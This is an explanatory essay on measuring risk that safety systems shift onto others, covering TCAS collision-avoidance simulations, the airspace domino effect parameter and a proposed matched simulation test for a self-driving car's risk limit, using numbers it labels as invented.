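For decades, aviation safety engineers have rerun the same events with and without a safety system. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) simulated 500,000 encounters between two aircraft, with and without TCAS. Without it, about 0.3 per cent of encounters led to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

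A near-collision is *unresolved* if it happens both with and without TCAS, and *induced* if it happens only with TCAS. The table shows how common each type is when both aircraft have TCAS version 7.1, as a percentage of the near-collisions that occur without TCAS.

| Pilots' response | Unresolved | Induced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow instructions | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| One ignores instructions | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

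Even when one pilot ignores the collision-avoidance system, it reduces the danger by about 90 per cent overall. That figure combines a 94.7 per cent reduction with a 4.3 per cent addition, which falls on aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. This added, or induced, risk is about 14 times as high as when both pilots respond, while the unresolved risk, which the system fails to remove, is only about four times as high. One reason is that the system tells the two aircraft to move in opposite directions, so a pilot who obeys can fly into the path of one who doesn't.

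Espindle and colleagues link the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, to an earlier version of TCAS failing to reverse its instructions in time. In *Coloured Petri Net-based Traffic Collision Avoidance System encounter model*, Tang, Piera and Guasch model how TCAS might cause collisions.

Only part of induced risk is exported, because a collision between two aircraft endangers the people on both, including those the system was protecting. To find the exported part, engineers would have to count the harm to each aircraft separately and include any aircraft outside the original pair.

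Espindle and colleagues began to study the effect on those outside aircraft. Version 7.1 replaced some instructions to adjust vertical speed with an instruction to level off, and levelling off might have sent aircraft towards a third one. They recreated real encounters near Boston and found 28 that the new instruction would affect, with 49 other aircraft in the area. None of the 49 triggered a further warning under either version. Separation from them grew in 39 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 41 per cent and shrank slightly in 20 per cent.

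This is reassuring about the upgrade but weak evidence about TCAS as a whole, because it compares two versions of the system rather than flights with and without it. The sample is also small. If the 49 aircraft count as independent trials, zero warnings is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent.

### Conflicts that create more conflicts

In crowded airspace, an aircraft that avoids one neighbour may get in the way of another, which must then avoid a fourth. Researchers measure this with the *domino effect parameter*, which Sunil, Maas and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship Between Traffic Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Airspace*, trace to two papers from 2000. A conflict here is a predicted loss of safe separation, and it counts even if the aircraft go on to resolve it. If identical traffic produces $S_1$ conflicts when nobody makes avoidance manoeuvres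 and $S_2$ when everybody does, the parameter is

$$\text{DEP}=\frac{S_2}{S_1}-1.$$

Suppose there are 100 conflicts without manoeuvres. With manoeuvres, 10 of those never arise and 30 new ones appear, so the total is 120 and the parameter is 0.2.

The number can grow very quickly. If each manoeuvre creates $E$ new conflicts on average, and each of those needs a manoeuvre of its own, one original conflict leads to $1+E+E^2+\dots=1/(1-E)$ conflicts in total. That is 2 when $E$ is 0.5 and 10 when $E$ is 0.9. When $E$ reaches 1, the chain never ends. Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation*, give an approximation that depends on the traffic density $\rho$:

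$$\text{DEP}\approx\frac{\rho}{\rho_{\max}-\rho}.$$

At half of the maximum density $\rho_{\max}$, manoeuvres double the number of conflicts, and at 90 per cent they multiply it by ten. Similarly, a manoeuvre that is harmless on an empty road could cause a chain of hard braking at rush hour. A test for risk shifted onto others therefore has to include dense traffic.

Avoidance sometimes reduces the total number of conflicts, which gives a negative value. The earlier paper by Sunil and colleagues reports this at some densities, perhaps because the manoeuvres spread the aircraft out. Since real aircraft always avoid one another, $S_1$ can only come from a simulation.

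The parameter has two drawbacks as a measure of exported risk. It subtracts the conflicts that disappear from those that appear, so a value of zero could mean that nothing changed or that 30 aircraft took on a danger that 30 others escaped. It also counts conflicts without measuring how much harm they would do or to whom.

### A matched test for exported risk

A test for a self-driving car can combine these methods. Researchers train two versions of the car in the same way, except that only one has a limit on its own risk. They then run both through the same simulated trips, with identical weather, starting positions and random draws for how quickly each driver reacts. The other road users must respond to the car, unlike the fixed traffic in the motion-planning studies. Each run continues after the car has left, to include any crash that happens behind it. A run without the self-driving car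 would be the wrong comparison, because it would also measure the effect of adding a vehicle to traffic.

The results might look like these invented numbers, in injuries per 100,000 trips. An injury counts as prevented if it happens only without the limit, and as induced if it happens only with it.

| People injured | Without limit | With limit | Prevented | Induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the car itself | 20 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
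| In vehicles that collide with it | 24 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists it hits | 6 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| In crashes between other road users | 5 | 23 | 1 | 19 |

The car would look clearly successful in its own log, since injuries inside it fall from 20 to 8 and injuries in all its collisions fall from 50 to 33. But injuries to everyone outside the car rise from 35 to 48, so the exported risk $X$ is 13. That is one more than the 12 injuries the occupants avoid, so total injuries rise from 55 to 56. Almost all the added harm is in the last row.

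The last two columns also show how far to trust each row. If every injury outside the car came from a separate crash, a split of 19 induced to 1 prevented would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The 3 to 2 split for pedestrians and cyclists is almost no evidence of a real difference. The split for everyone outside the car is 26 to 13, and chance alone would produce one at least that uneven about one time in twenty. The researchers should therefore run more trips before relying on the figure for $X$.

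Matched runs can produce different crashes even if neither version is more dangerous, because a car that reaches a junction a second later meets different traffic from then on. To measure this effect, the researchers can run the version without the limit twice, delaying the second start by a tenth of a second. If the delay alone causes 5 injuries and prevents 5, they should expect about as many of each by chance in the main comparison. They should also train several copies of each version, because two copies of the same design can learn to drive differently.

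Training another version of the agent with a limit that also covers harm to everyone outside the car would test whether widening the limit helps. If $X$ falls to about zero and the occupants keep most of their protection, the narrow limit was the problem. If $X$ stays high, the new limit may still leave out crashes between other road users, or the training may have failed to enforce it.

All of this depends on how well the simulated drivers imitate real ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can predict one policy's crash rate accurately but get another's wrong, because the new policy may behave oddly and confuse people in a way nobody modelled. This objection is especially relevant here, since surprising other drivers is one of the main ways to shift risk onto them. Researchers can repeat the test with drivers who are slower, more distracted or more likely to swerve,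 and check whether $X$ keeps the same sign. They can also recreate recorded encounters, as Espindle and colleagues did, although the first attempt near Boston reproduced only about a quarter of the original warnings.
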